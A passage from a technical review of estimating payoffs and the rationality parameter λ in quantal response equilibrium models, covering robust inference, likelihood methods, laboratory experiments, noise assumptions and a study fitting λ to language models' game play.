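The thresholds are so large because they use worst-case bounds at every step. Econometricians have a more precise approach to a related problem. Instrumental variables regression relies on outside variation, like the subsidy for late shows in the café example, and gives unreliable answers when that variation is weak. *Weak Identification with Many Instruments* (2023) describes their solution of testing each possible parameter value separately and keeping the values that the test does not reject. The test must have the correct error rate however weak the identification is.

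For a QRE, the observer can calculate the residual r = X̂θ − τŷ for a candidate (θ, τ). If the candidate is correct, r differs from zero only because of sampling error, and its covariance matrix V can be calculated from the frequencies. The statistic rᵀV⁻¹r then has approximately a chi-squared distribution with m + n − 2 degrees of freedom. The calculation does not divide by σ̂, so it remains valid when X lacks full rank.

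In the sample of 2,500 rounds, the test rejects a candidate at the 5% level if the statistic exceeds 5.99. The statistic is 2.0 for both (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71) at every temperature τ, so the set always includes them. It includes (0.71, −0.71) only at temperatures above about 6.5. If the observer knows that τ is at most 1, the remaining reward vectors all lie within about nine degrees of the diagonal. This is much more informative than the set of all directions, although the sign remains undetermined.

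An unbounded range for the temperature is correct when the data identify it only weakly. *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification* (2026) cites Dufour's result that, under weak identification, any interval guaranteed to be bounded has a confidence level of zero. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is always bounded, so it can look precise and still miss the true value.

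The shape of a robust set also helps diagnose problems. *Identification robust inference for moments based analysis of linear dynamic panel data* (2021) explains that an unbounded set indicates weak identification and an empty set indicates a wrong model. A QRE model can produce an empty set only if it has more equations than it needs to fit the play.

This approach is computationally demanding because the observer has to search over all the weights and the temperature together. *Confidence Sets under Weak Identification* warns that a poor search can distort the result even when the underlying test is valid.

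### Likelihood methods

An observer can choose the parameters that make the observed actions most probable, instead of solving the linear equations. The observer computes the QRE for each candidate β, sums the log-probabilities it assigns to the observed actions, and picks the β with the highest total.

Unseen actions cause no difficulty because a logit QRE gives every action a positive probability, which is another advantage over Nash equilibrium. *Non-strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, a 2022 paper on estimating payoff values from play, notes that under exact best response, a single inconsistent action can give the entire dataset zero probability. The paper therefore approximates best response with a logit rule and a high λ.

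Bland and Turocy (2024), in *Quantal response equilibrium as a structural model for estimation*, compare the full likelihood with a shortcut. The shortcut takes the observed frequencies as the opponent's true strategy, calculates each action's expected payoff and fits a logit response to those payoffs. Both approaches give the right answer when the frequencies are exactly those of a QRE, but they can differ in finite samples. Normalised least squares also treats observed frequencies as the strategies that players respond to, but it fits log-ratios rather than a likelihood.

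Their simulations use an auction with known payoffs, two bidders and six possible values for each bidder. For each true λ they generated 200 samples with 40 bids per value. These are the median estimates in the version with lower values:

| True λ | Shortcut | Full likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 3.83 | 3.97 |
| 8 | 7.39 | 8.10 |
| 16 | 12.90 | 16.10 |

The shortcut makes the bidders look noisier than they are, and the bias grows with their precision. This is probably because the observed frequencies contain sampling error that the bidders never responded to. Bland and Turocy also find games in which the bias can go either way, so there is no general correction.

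When payoffs are unknown, the full likelihood also has the advantage of weighting common and rare actions appropriately. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021) describes a version for dynamic games that maximises the likelihood while requiring the choice probabilities to form an equilibrium. This estimator has the smallest possible variance in large samples, but finding the best solution may require searching over many local optima. *Approximate computation and estimation of quantal response equilibrium through simulation* (Bland, 2026) proposes a Bayesian method that also works when a game has several equilibria.

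Using a likelihood can't fix a rank failure. In the search game with frequencies of 51% and 49%, β = (0.04, −0.04) reproduces the observed play exactly, so it has the highest likelihood. The true direction has a log-likelihood only 1.0 lower over 2,500 rounds, whatever the size of the rewards. An analyst could see the problem from the nearly flat likelihood, but would miss it by looking only at the best estimate.

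Nor can it determine the reward scale, because the likelihood is the same at every point on the ray (kθ, kτ).

### Two-by-two games and traffic

Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, use likelihood methods to study drivers who choose whether to go or wait at a crossing. One of their methods estimates a reward vector w and a rationality parameter λ for each player. It assumes that each player gives a logit response to the other's most recent action, rather than playing a QRE, and it derives the likelihood from the long-run frequencies of this process. They argue that computing a QRE is intractable in general, although Bland and Turocy note that it is not demanding in games of this size.

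The scale ambiguity affects this model too, because doubling λ and halving w leaves the likelihood unchanged. The published method requires λ to be nonnegative but states no normalisation for w.

In a simulated game of chicken, the true weights were (0.3, 0.7) for one player and (0.4, 0.6) for the other.

| Observations | Fitted λ for each player | Average absolute error in w |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.155 |
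| 1,000 | 2 and 2 | 0.433 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.131 |

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues attribute the jump at 1,000 observations to more deterministic play, which they say makes the method more sensitive to sampling noise. The scale ambiguity offers a simpler explanation. If λ is four times as large, dividing the weights by four gives the same likelihood. Dividing the true weights by four would produce an average error of 0.375, close to the reported error.

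This game has two problems besides scale. First, the players' actions are independent in the logit process's long-run distribution, so the method has to estimate six parameters from only two free numbers, the frequencies with which each player goes. Second, the data came from a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal can link the players' actions, so the model may not have been able to fit the data at all.

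In a traffic simulation without such signals, the researchers compared a version that fixed both λs at 1 with one that estimated them as 1 and 3. Both predicted 72.6% of actions correctly, but the second matched the joint frequencies better. They conclude that estimating λ captures differences in the drivers' rationality. But if w were unrestricted, tripling the second driver's weights would achieve the same fit with both λs fixed at 1. The improvement must therefore come from an unstated restriction on w or from the search for the best parameters, and neither is evidence that one driver is more rational than the other.

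## Measuring rationality when payoffs are known

In laboratory games the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the analyst knows θ. If players care only about those payoffs, there is no scale ambiguity, and the only unknown is the temperature τ, or equivalently λ = 1/τ.

### One unknown and several equations

With payoffs known, τ is the only unknown in each row of Xθ = τy. The entry of Xθ is an action's expected payoff advantage over the reference action, and the entry of y is the logarithm of their probability ratio. Dividing the first by the second gives τ, unless the two actions are equally likely. An m by n game has m + n − 2 independent equations for one unknown, so the model is overidentified. If the players share a temperature, all the values of τ must agree, and they must be positive.

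In the search game, suppose the experimenter pays 2 for a find in place 1 and 1 for a find in place 2. The searcher searches each place half the time, and the hider chooses place 1 a third of the time. The hider loses 0.5 less on average in place 2 and chooses it twice as often, so the temperature is τ = 0.5/log 2 = 0.721 and λ = 1/τ = 1.39. The searcher expects 2/3 from either place, so the searcher's equation is 0 = τ × 0, which holds at any temperature.

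The searcher's equation can still provide a test of the model. If the hider chose place 1 with probability 0.4, the searcher would expect 0.8 from place 1 and 0.6 from place 2, and no finite temperature could explain the searcher choosing both places equally often.

In some games, λ cannot be recovered from play. Suppose the same strategies are an equilibrium at two different values, λ and λ′. If two actions differ in expected payoff by D, the log-ratio of their probabilities must equal both λD and λ′D, so D is zero and the actions are equally likely. Play can therefore be the same at two values of λ only if it is uniform. All of a player's actions then have the same expected payoff, so uniform play is also a Nash equilibrium and a QRE at every λ, as in symmetric matching pennies. Bland and Turocy point out that this also happens in pure coordination games, although these can have other equilibria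 too.

### Early estimates

McKelvey and Palfrey avoided this problem by using data from Jack Ochs's experiment on an asymmetric version of matching pennies. The row player chooses U or D and the column player chooses L or R. The row player gets 4 points at (U, L) and 1 at (D, R), while the column player gets 1 point at (U, R) and at (D, L). In Nash equilibrium, the row player chooses U half the time and the column player chooses L 20% of the time. Raising the row player's payoff at (U, L) doesn't change the row player's Nash strategy, but it can change the QRE.

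McKelvey and Palfrey converted the points to 1982 US cents, at 0.28 cents per point for the row player and 1.11 cents for the column player, because the experiment paid the two roles at different rates. They then chose the λ whose equilibrium made the observed play most likely. The table shows their estimates, as replicated by Bland and Turocy, next to the values that each player's equation gives separately.

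| Periods | Row player chooses U | Column player chooses L | λ from row player | λ from column player | Joint estimate of λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 0.527 | 0.366 | 0.47 | 9.1 | 1.86 |
| 17–32 | 0.573 | 0.393 | 1.09 | 2.67 | 1.57 |
| 33–48 | 0.610 | 0.302 | 3.15 | 3.42 | 3.31 |
| 49–52 | 0.455 | 0.285 | −1.5 | −9.2 | Infinite |

In periods 33–48 the two equations nearly agree, and the fitted equilibrium is within half a percentage point of both frequencies. This is good evidence for the model, because one parameter accounts for both frequencies.

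In periods 1–16, the joint estimate describes neither player. The fitted equilibrium has the row player choosing U 61.5% of the time, almost nine percentage points more often than observed. The column players strongly favoured R, although it earned them only 0.06 cents more than L on average. They may have overestimated how often the row players would choose U, whereas a QRE requires correct expectations.

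In the last four periods, both players chose the worse-paying action more often, so no positive λ fits either of them. The row player could expect 0.32 cents from U and 0.20 from D but chose D 54.5% of the time. The infinite estimate of λ means only that the Nash equilibrium is the model's closest fit to the observed play.

McKelvey and Palfrey also fitted larger games. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, quotes their estimates of λ as about 1.3 for O'Neill's four-action game and 0.25 for Rapoport and Boebel's five-action game. A player choosing between two actions whose expected payoffs differ by one cent picks the better one 79% of the time at λ = 1.3 and 56% of the time at λ = 0.25. In O'Neill's game, a λ of 1.3 implies that the row player uses the first action 36% of the time and the column player 43%, compared with 40% for both in Nash equilibrium.

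### Two ways to estimate λ

The joint estimates in the table come from solving for the equilibrium at each λ. The shortcut described earlier instead calculates expected payoffs from observed play, and it gives estimates of 1.01, 1.52, 3.34 and 0 for the four blocks of Ochs's data.

The methods nearly agree in periods 33–48, when play was close to a QRE, but in the last block one estimates perfect rationality and the other purely random play. The shortcut sets λ so that the fitted responses would earn the same total payoff against observed play as the players did. If the players earned less than they would have by choosing at random, its estimate is λ = 0. Bland and Turocy show that this can easily happen when play is very close to a mixed Nash equilibrium, because the payoff differences there are tiny and a small deviation can make a player's more common action the worse one.

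In two-by-two zero-sum games, the strategies fitted by the shortcut are themselves a QRE, but generally at a different λ from the shortcut's estimate. In the earlier sample of 1,000 rounds of the search game, the searcher chose place 1 in 510 rounds and the hider chose it in 320. The true λ is 1.39. Solving for the equilibrium gives an estimate of about 1.42 and the shortcut gives 1.41, but the shortcut's fitted strategies are an equilibrium only at λ = 1.63. An analyst who put the shortcut's estimate into an equilibrium solver would therefore get different predictions from the ones that fitted the data.

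The shortcut can also create false differences between experimental treatments. In Bland and Turocy's auction simulations with a true λ of 16, the shortcut's median estimate was 12.9 when bidders' values for the item were low and 15.0 when they were high. Solving for the equilibrium gave about 16 in both cases. A researcher using the shortcut might wrongly conclude that higher values make people bid more carefully.

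Neither method is precise in small samples. Turocy simulated 100 samples of 50 plays each from Ochs's game with a true λ of 1.5. The equilibrium method's estimates ranged from 0 to 5.2, and half fell outside the range 1.05 to 1.88. The shortcut gave a lower estimate in 86% of the samples. Turocy presents two further simulations as tests on the O'Neill and Rapoport–Boebel games, but his code uses Ochs's game in both, so these simulations don't show whether the pattern extends to other games.

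The shortcut's advantage is speed. In 2016 Turocy put the practical limit for the equilibrium method at about 100 strategies in total. Bland and Turocy argue that researchers often give up on the equilibrium method too early, because methods that trace the equilibria as λ rises work well in many of the games that experimenters use.

### Units and stakes

λ is measured in units of one over payoff, so estimates from experiments that pay in different currencies have to be converted before they can be compared. The units also affect whether two players appear to share a λ. In periods 33–48 of Ochs's experiment, the separate estimates were 3.15 for the row player and 3.42 for the column player with payoffs measured in cents. With payoffs measured in points, they would be 0.88 and 3.81, because the column player's points were worth four times as much. An analyst who used the payoff table without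 the exchange rates would conclude that the column players were over four times as precise as the row players.

Even when payoffs are in a common currency, λ may change with the stakes. If the experimenter multiplies every payoff in the search game by four and λ stays at 1.39, the searcher's probability of choosing place 1 should fall from 50% to 38%, and the hider's from 33% to 30%. If play stays the same, the estimated λ falls to a quarter of its value, from 1.39 to 0.35.

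McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) tested this prediction in asymmetric matching pennies games with payoffs of different sizes and found little support for it. Mookherjee and Sopher (1997) likewise note that larger payoffs did not significantly change outcomes in some earlier experiments. These results suggest that the noise in such games grows roughly in proportion to the stakes.

Larger stakes seem to affect play in centipede games, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass and let the total payoff grow. In Nash equilibrium the first player ends the game immediately. Goeree and colleagues, in their primer on QRE, report that fewer than 10% of first movers do this in ordinary laboratory experiments. When Parco, Rapoport and Stein (2002) offered potential payoffs in the thousands of dollars, players ended the game earlier, although most first movers still passed. A fixed λ predicts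 earlier endings, but they would also occur if λ fell by less than the stakes rose.

So a researcher can't treat λ as a fixed trait, measuring it in a low-stakes experiment and applying it to a high-stakes contract. Some researchers multiply λ by the range of payoffs to get a unitless number. This is a good summary if play doesn't respond to the stakes, but adding one extreme payoff that almost never occurs would raise the number even if behaviour stayed the same.

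### When money is not utility

All these estimates treat money as utility, which assumes that players value each extra dollar equally and care only about their own earnings. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) designed a game that tests the first assumption. Actions U and L are safe, and D and R are risky. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

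| | L (safe) | R (risky) |
|---|---|---|
| U (safe) | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
| D (risky) | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

The row players chose U 47% of the time. Against this play, R paid the column players 201 on average and L paid 181, yet they chose R only 35% of the time. No positive λ can explain this. Goeree and colleagues prove that if players value money linearly, the column player chooses R at least half the time in every QRE of this game, whether or not the noise is logit.

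They then replaced each payment x with the utility x^(1 − r), where a higher r means more risk aversion. Changing r also changes the scale of utility, which changes what a given temperature means. To keep the scale fixed, they set the utility of the worst payoff to 0 and that of the best to 1. They estimated r at 0.44 and the temperature at 0.150. With this r, the row players' choices alone give a temperature of about 0.16 and the column players' about 0.14, so the contradiction disappears.

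That agreement is weak evidence by itself, because two parameters can easily fit two frequencies. The similarity across experiments is more convincing, since the same method gives an r of 0.42 for Ochs's three games and 0.43 for the games of McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber. When the players from the 2002 experiment chose between lotteries on their own, their choices implied an r of 0.31.

It is less clear whether r measures risk aversion. Ochs paid his subjects in lottery tickets for a cash prize, which in theory makes utility linear in tickets however risk-averse the players are. Goeree and colleagues infer that the tickets failed to make people risk-neutral. But players may underweight large payoffs for some other reason, in which case r reflects that underweighting instead of risk aversion.

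Risk aversion could also explain part of the weak response to stakes. With r = 0.43, quadrupling the money multiplies utility differences by only 4^0.57, or 2.2. But a logit player with a fixed λ should still respond to a change of that size.

### Using money to measure other motives

If players also care about something other than their own earnings, the weight on that motive becomes another unknown. Researchers usually fix the weight on the player's own money at 1, so that both the other weight and the temperature are expressed in money.

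Suppose a player can give up $1 so that someone else receives $2, and does so 40% of the time. When the other person would receive $4, the player does so 60% of the time. If a dollar for the other person is worth α dollars to the player, the logit equations are

λ(2α − 1) = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.405

λ(4α − 1) = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405.

The two equations give α = 1/3 and λ = 1.22 per dollar. An analyst who assumed that the player was selfish would get a λ of 0.405 from the top equation and −0.405 from the bottom one. If the weight on the player's own dollar were also unknown, the choices would show only that it was three times the weight on the other person's dollar.

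In a game, the analyst would average these gains over the opponent's play in the same way. Bland and Turocy tested this approach with auction bidders who get a "joy of winning" worth an extra $1 each time they win. Their median estimates of this amount were between $0.99 and $1.01 when they solved for the equilibrium, and between $0.96 and $1.01 with the shortcut. They chose this example over risk aversion, which bends the utility function and makes λ hard to interpret. They note that common models of altruism and dislike of inequality have a similar structure.

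### Language models

Researchers have begun to fit λ to the play of AI language models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, which first appeared in March 2026 under another title, covers 1,855 games among seven models. In its main game, each player receives a private number from 1 to 6, claims a number at least that high and decides when to challenge the opponent's claim. The corrected version gives these estimates:

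| Model | λ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 |

These numbers depend on both the models' preferences and the sampling temperature T, which the user controls. A language model gives a score to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the decoder picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T). Suppose the model answers with a single token and its scores equal κ times the expected payoffs. Its choices are then logit with λ = κ/T, so halving T doubles λ without changing the model. If the model writes out its reasoning first, T also affects the reasoning, so multiplying λ by T no longer recovers κ.

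The researchers collected all the data in the table at T = 1. They also ran Claude Haiku for ten games at each of four temperatures. When it held a low number, it bluffed 57% of the time at T = 0.3 and 55% at T = 1. If bluffing were a single logit choice, the rate at T = 1 would imply 67% at T = 0.3. But each rate has a standard error of about five points, so the experiment can't confirm or rule out this relationship.

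A more basic problem is that the estimate of λ used payoffs that differ from the game's. For example, the estimator credits an honest player with the number claimed, but the game pays 3 points for having the higher claim. The fitted λ therefore measures how closely choices follow a formula that the models never saw. The researchers describe it as a summary of fit, not a measure of rationality, and the corrected version drops the original comparison with humans.

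In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the estimate of λ was zero for all six models with usable data. Under the logit rule this means random choice, yet about 90% or more of the valid responses across the experiment were cooperative. As in the last block of Ochs's experiment, the estimate was zero because the choices went against the assumed payoffs. The first version had reported a λ of 1.10 for a seventh model, Kimi K2, but 78% of its responses were empty because it ran out of tokens, and the software had recorded each as a defection.

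The wording of the instructions can affect play as much as the payoffs do. Playing the claims game against itself, GPT-4o-mini bluffed on 8% of its low numbers when the instructions used the language of claims and bluffs, and on 67% when they described the same payoffs formally. Claude Haiku bluffed on 59% under both sets of instructions. At least for GPT-4o-mini, a λ fitted under one set of instructions may not predict play under another, even with the same payoffs and sampling temperature.

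## What depends on logit noise and a shared temperature

The log-ratio equations hold only for logit noise. More generally, the payoff gap between two actions is sG(p), where p is the probability of the better action, s is the scale of the noise, and G depends on the distribution of the shocks. For logit noise, G(p) is the log-odds. Normal noise gives nearly the same relative payoffs as logit noise when both actions are common, but not when one is rare. Suppose a player takes the worse action 1% of the time in one game and 0.01% of the time in another. The payoff gap in the second game is 2.0 times as large under logit noise and 1.6 times as large under normal noise. If the noise can have any distribution, there is no limit to how far these ratios can differ.

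### Noise that explains everything

Haile and colleagues proved this for the reading of QRE in which players add random shocks to expected payoffs. Take any finite game with known payoffs and any strategies that give every action a positive probability. Some distribution of shocks then makes those strategies a QRE. This remains true if each shock must have a mean of zero and each player's shocks must satisfy either one of these restrictions:

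- The shocks to different actions are independent, but can have different distributions.
- The shocks to different actions have the same distribution, but can depend on one another.

The theorem doesn't cover shocks that are both independent and identically distributed, as logit shocks are.

The proof does not require solving for an equilibrium, because fixing the strategies we want to explain also fixes each action's expected payoff. We can then choose each player's shocks separately to produce the right probabilities. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, illustrate this with a choice between payoffs of 1 and 2. To make the player choose the worse option 90% of the time with independent shocks, we can give the better option no shock and the worse one a shock of 2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, but 90% of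 the time it makes the worse option appear to be worth 3, more than the better option's 2.

To make the shocks identically distributed, we can draw the better option's shock uniformly between −10 and 10. We add 2 to get the worse option's shock, and subtract 20 if the result exceeds 10. Both shocks then have the same uniform distribution, but the worse option's shock is larger by 2 in 90% of draws. Haile and colleagues extend both constructions to any number of actions.

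If every payoff matrix can produce every pattern of play, we can't learn anything about the payoffs from play in one game. In the search game, rewards of (2.77, 1.39), (−5, 3) and (0, 0) all fit the observed frequencies with suitable shocks. The identified set contains every reward vector, even though X has full column rank, because the rank theorem applies only to the logit equations. More data would make the logit estimates more precise but wouldn't test the logit assumption.

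Haile and colleagues do not see this as a criticism of QRE itself. They conclude that a good fit is informative only to the extent that the assumed noise rules out other behaviour. Logit noise usually rules out a lot, but not always. In one three-action game that McKelvey and Palfrey studied, players with a high enough λ almost never take one of the actions. They can divide their choices between the other two in nearly any proportion, as long as they choose a particular one at least as often as the other. A good logit fit in that game would be little evidence for the logit form.

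### Restricting how players respond

One reply is to restrict the response to payoffs directly, without describing the shocks. Goeree and colleagues call an equilibrium a regular QRE if each player's response satisfies four axioms:

- **Interiority:** every action has a positive probability.
- **Continuity:** probabilities change smoothly with expected payoffs.
- **Responsiveness:** raising one action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, makes that action more likely.
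- **Monotonicity:** an action with a higher expected payoff is more likely than one with a lower expected payoff.

Liu and Maccheroni (2023), in *Rationalization, Quantal Response Equilibrium, and Robust Action Distributions in Populations*, explain that researchers often treated this kind of model and the shock-based kind as equivalent until Haile and colleagues' result forced them to distinguish the two.

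Monotonicity excludes the examples above, in which the player usually picks the worse option. Shocks produce monotone choices if they are interchangeable, that is, if swapping the actions' labels doesn't change the shocks' joint distribution. Unequal variances can break this condition. Suppose three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and their shocks are independent and normal. If the variance is 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the others, the player picks the worst option about 26% of the time and almost never picks the middle one. Goeree and colleagues put the probability of picking the worst option at about one half, which would require a much larger variance. They know of no systematic evidence that people behave this way.

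The axioms can rule out a lot of behaviour. In one version of matching pennies, the row player gets 9 for (Up, Left), 1 for (Down, Right) and −1 otherwise, while the column player gets −1 in those two cells and 1 in the others. In any regular QRE, the row player chooses Up at least half the time and the column player chooses Left between one-sixth and one-half of the time. The region within these bounds covers one-sixth of all possible combinations of choice probabilities. If the payoff of 9 falls to 0, the old and new regions share only the point where both players choose each action half the time.

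The axioms also allow a power rule, under which an action's probability is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power 1/μ, where μ measures the noise and all payoffs are positive. With μ fixed, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves play unchanged, so an observer who knew μ still could not recover the reward scale. Under the logit rule, knowing τ is enough if X has full rank. Goeree and colleagues report that the power rule fitted better in an experiment where payoffs rose from several dollars to several hundred.

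With three or more actions, the logit rule is much stricter than monotonicity. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, give an example in which a player's best action beats the middle one by twice as much as the middle one beats the worst. Choosing the worst, middle and best actions 3%, 35% and 62% of the time is monotone, because better actions are played more often, but no logit response can produce these frequencies, whatever the player's λ. An analyst who used the logit rule to infer payoffs from them would conclude that the gap between the worst and middle actions was 4.3 times the gap between the middle and best ones, when the true ratio is one half. Velez and Brown also prove that if any player has at least three actions, no collection of shock distributions that always gives monotone play can generate all monotone play, so the problem is not specific to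 logit.

*Monotonicity and Bracketing in Games* (Sandomirskiy, Sung and colleagues, 2025) also gives an argument for the logit rule itself. It considers people who play two unrelated games at once and earn the sum of the payoffs. It assumes that people tend to choose actions with higher expected payoffs, and that one acceptable prediction is that they choose independently in each game. Only Nash equilibrium and logit QRE satisfy these assumptions. The exponential appears because payoffs add across the two games while probabilities multiply.

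The argument also requires λ to be the same in every game when payoffs are in the same units. In the experiments described earlier, larger stakes had little effect on play, which is evidence against this. Neither assumption relates one player to another, so the argument does not support a shared temperature.

### Testing the model across games

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across several games, assuming the shocks have the same distribution in all of them. In *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018) turn this idea into a statistical test that doesn't assume a particular distribution.

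Let u_t(a) be a player's expected payoff from action a in game t, and π_t(a) its probability. Take any cycle of games that ends where it began. If the player's choices come from a QRE with the same shocks throughout, then

Σ_t Σ_a π_t(a)[u_{t+1}(a) − u_t(a)] ≤ 0.

This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. To derive it, let S(u) be the average value of the highest payoff after adding the shocks. S is convex, and its slope with respect to u(a) is the probability of action a. A convex function lies above its tangents, so S(u_{t+1}) is at least S(u_t) plus the inner sum. Adding these inequalities around the cycle cancels every S and leaves the condition. For two games, it simplifies to

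Σ_a [π_2(a) − π_1(a)][u_2(a) − u_1(a)] ≥ 0,

which means that probabilities must, on balance, move in the same direction as payoffs.

Melo and colleagues tested the condition with four "Joker" games, in which each player picks one of three cards and the payoffs depend on the pair. Only the row player's payoffs differed between games. Each of the 96 participants played 40 rounds, in both roles, against randomly changing opponents. The four games give 20 distinct cycles, and each cycle gives one inequality per role, for a total of 40.

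The pooled data violated the condition, with a test statistic of 68.2 against a 5% critical value of 30.0. All the violations came from the row players. Against the column players' actual choices, card 1 paid 0.3 more than card 2 in the third game and 1.9 less in the fourth. But on average the row players chose card 1 more often in the fourth game than in the third (47% vs. 34%) and card 2 less often (22% vs. 46%). Allowing for risk aversion did not change the pooled results.

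Melo and colleagues suggest that pooling people with different shocks may explain the violation. It could do so here because the groups playing the four games were not the same. If the same people play every game and face the same expected payoffs, pooling them cannot cause a violation, because an average of convex functions is convex. The row players may also have misjudged their opponents.

They tested each person separately, using the person's own play in the other role as their belief about opponents, and rejected the model for 29 of the 96 people at the 5% level. They emphasise that they could not reject it for most people, but chance alone would produce only about five rejections. The test also has little power to detect violations with 40 rounds, and their simulations of its power used at least 1,000 rounds.

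The inequality can also miss violations. Haile and colleagues propose a stricter comparison, which ranks actions by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to another and requires that, for every k, the combined probability of the top k actions not fall. The two-game inequality doesn't imply this condition, although Melo and colleagues state that it does. If three actions' expected payoffs rise by 2, 1 and 0 and their probabilities change by 0.2, −0.3 and 0.1, the inequality holds because the sum of the products is 0.1, but the combined probability of the top two actions falls by 0.1.

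An observer could also use cyclic monotonicity to learn about unknown rewards. Replacing each expected payoff with the average features multiplied by θ makes the inequality linear in θ. Each cycle of games would then rule out some reward vectors, as long as the rewards and the shocks are the same in every game. The scale of θ would remain unknown, because multiplying θ by a positive number does not change whether the inequality holds.

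### Trusting only the order of the probabilities

Suppose an observer of a single game assumes only that players choose better actions more often and equally good actions equally often. Then only the signs of the log-ratios matter, not their sizes. For any two of a player's actions a and a′, if the player chooses a more often, a must have the higher expected payoff, and if the player chooses them equally often, their expected payoffs must be equal.

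In the search game, the searcher chooses the two places equally often, so θ1 = 2θ2. The hider prefers place 2, so θ1 > θ2. Together, these conditions imply that both rewards are positive. The observer therefore still learns the exact direction of the reward vector, but not its size relative to the noise.

That conclusion depends on an exact tie. The table shows what happens if the searcher's frequency changes by one percentage point while the hider still chooses place 1 a third of the time.

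| Searcher chooses place 1 | What the order implies | θ1/θ2 under the logit rule |
|---|---|---|
| 49% | θ1 is between 1.04θ2 and 2θ2, and both are positive | 1.92 |
| 50% | θ1 = 2θ2, and both are positive | 2 |
| 51% | θ1 is greater than both 2θ2 and 0.96θ2 | 2.10 |

At 51%, the order is consistent with rewards of (−0.5, −1), so the observer can no longer tell whether the searcher wants to find the hider. The logit estimate hardly changes, because under the logit rule a 51–49 split implies a very small difference in payoffs.

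The order identifies which actions pay more against the opponent's usual play, and ties give exact ratios. It doesn't show how much more an action pays or how noisy the players are. Even an observer who knows the length of θ can't recover a temperature from the order. The earlier rank failures also remain if the noise responds only to payoff differences, because moving along a null direction doesn't change any expected payoff difference.

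### Separate temperatures

Liao and colleagues and Virk and colleagues assume logit noise with the same temperature for both players. Suppose instead that the row player has temperature τ1 and the column player has τ2. Let X1 and y1 be the row player's part of the equations, and X2 and y2 the column player's. The equations become

X1θ = τ1y1 and X2θ = τ2y2.

Moving everything to the left gives a system whose right-hand side is zero, with d + 2 unknowns (θ, τ1, τ2) and the matrix

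[ X1  −y1   0  ]
[ X2   0   −y2 ]

The true parameters and all their positive multiples solve this system. They are the only valid solutions if and only if the null space has one dimension. If it contained another independent direction, the observer could add a small amount of it to the true parameters, keep both temperatures positive and get a different explanation of the same play. The matrix must therefore have rank d + 1, which requires m + n − 2 to be at least d + 1. With a shared temperature, m + n − 2 only has to be at least d.

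The search game has two equations and four unknowns, so it fails this test. But the searcher in the running example is indifferent between the places, so y1 is zero and τ1 drops out of the equations. The observer still finds that θ is (2.77, 1.39) in units of the hider's temperature, while the searcher's temperature could be any positive number.

If the searcher isn't indifferent, the recovered rewards depend on the ratio of the two players' temperatures. With rewards of (1, 0) and a shared temperature of 1, the searcher chooses place 1 with probability 0.588 and the hider chooses it with probability 0.357. The other rows of this table fit the same frequencies.

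| τ1/τ2 | θ1/τ2 | θ2/τ2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.91 |
| 3 | −0.27 | −1.82 |

The observer can conclude that a find in place 2 is worth nothing only if the hider and searcher have the same temperature. If the searcher is twice as noisy as the hider, the same play implies that the searcher would rather not find the hider there.

Larger games can provide enough equations. With ten actions per player and five features, there are 18 equations for seven unknowns, so an observer can usually recover τ1/τ2 and check whether it equals 1. Knowing the length of θ would then determine both temperatures. With unrestricted payoffs, however, no number of actions is enough, because the earlier payoffs without interaction, now written with two temperatures as τ1 log μ(a) − τ2 log ν(b), still fit any play.

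Even a well-identified ratio measures relative noise only if one player values a win as much as the other minds the corresponding loss. A hider who minds each loss twice as much behaves like one with half the temperature.

Separate temperatures also weaken tests of the model when the payoffs are known. Goeree and colleagues show that in their matching pennies game with a payoff of 9, any play strictly inside the regular QRE region is a logit QRE for some pair of temperatures. For example, if the row player chooses Up 70% of the time and the column player chooses Left 30% of the time, the temperatures are 1.89 and 0.94. A perfect fit with two temperatures therefore shows only that the probabilities are in the right order. Haile and colleagues note that McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber let the parameter differ between players after a shared one failed to fit their data.

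In a general-sum game, each player has a separate scale. If the café gains 2τ1 from opening and the theatre gains 4τ2, the theatre has twice as much at stake only if the two temperatures are equal. Comparing their stakes therefore requires outside information, such as a payment of known value to each of them.

### Pooling people with different temperatures

Experimenters often combine the choices of many people and fit one λ. For a symmetric two-action game played within one population, Golman (2011) proves in *Homogeneity Bias in Models of Discrete Choice with Bounded Rationality* that the fitted λ is below the population's average λ unless everyone has the same λ. The proof assumes that the two actions have different equilibrium payoffs, that people respond in the same general way (for example, by the logit rule) and differ only in λ, and that the shocks are interchangeable and have a distribution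 with a single peak.

The bias arises because accuracy has diminishing returns. Raising λ from 1 to 2 prevents more mistakes than raising it from 2 to 3, so careful players can't make up for the mistakes of careless ones. The bias also depends on the payoff gap. If half of the players have a λ of 1 and half have a λ of 3, the average is 2, but the fitted value varies:

| Payoff gap between the actions | How often players choose the better action | Fitted λ |
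|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.0% | 1.99 |
| 1 | 84.2% | 1.67 |
| 3 | 97.6% | 1.24 |
| 10 | 99.998% | 1.07 |

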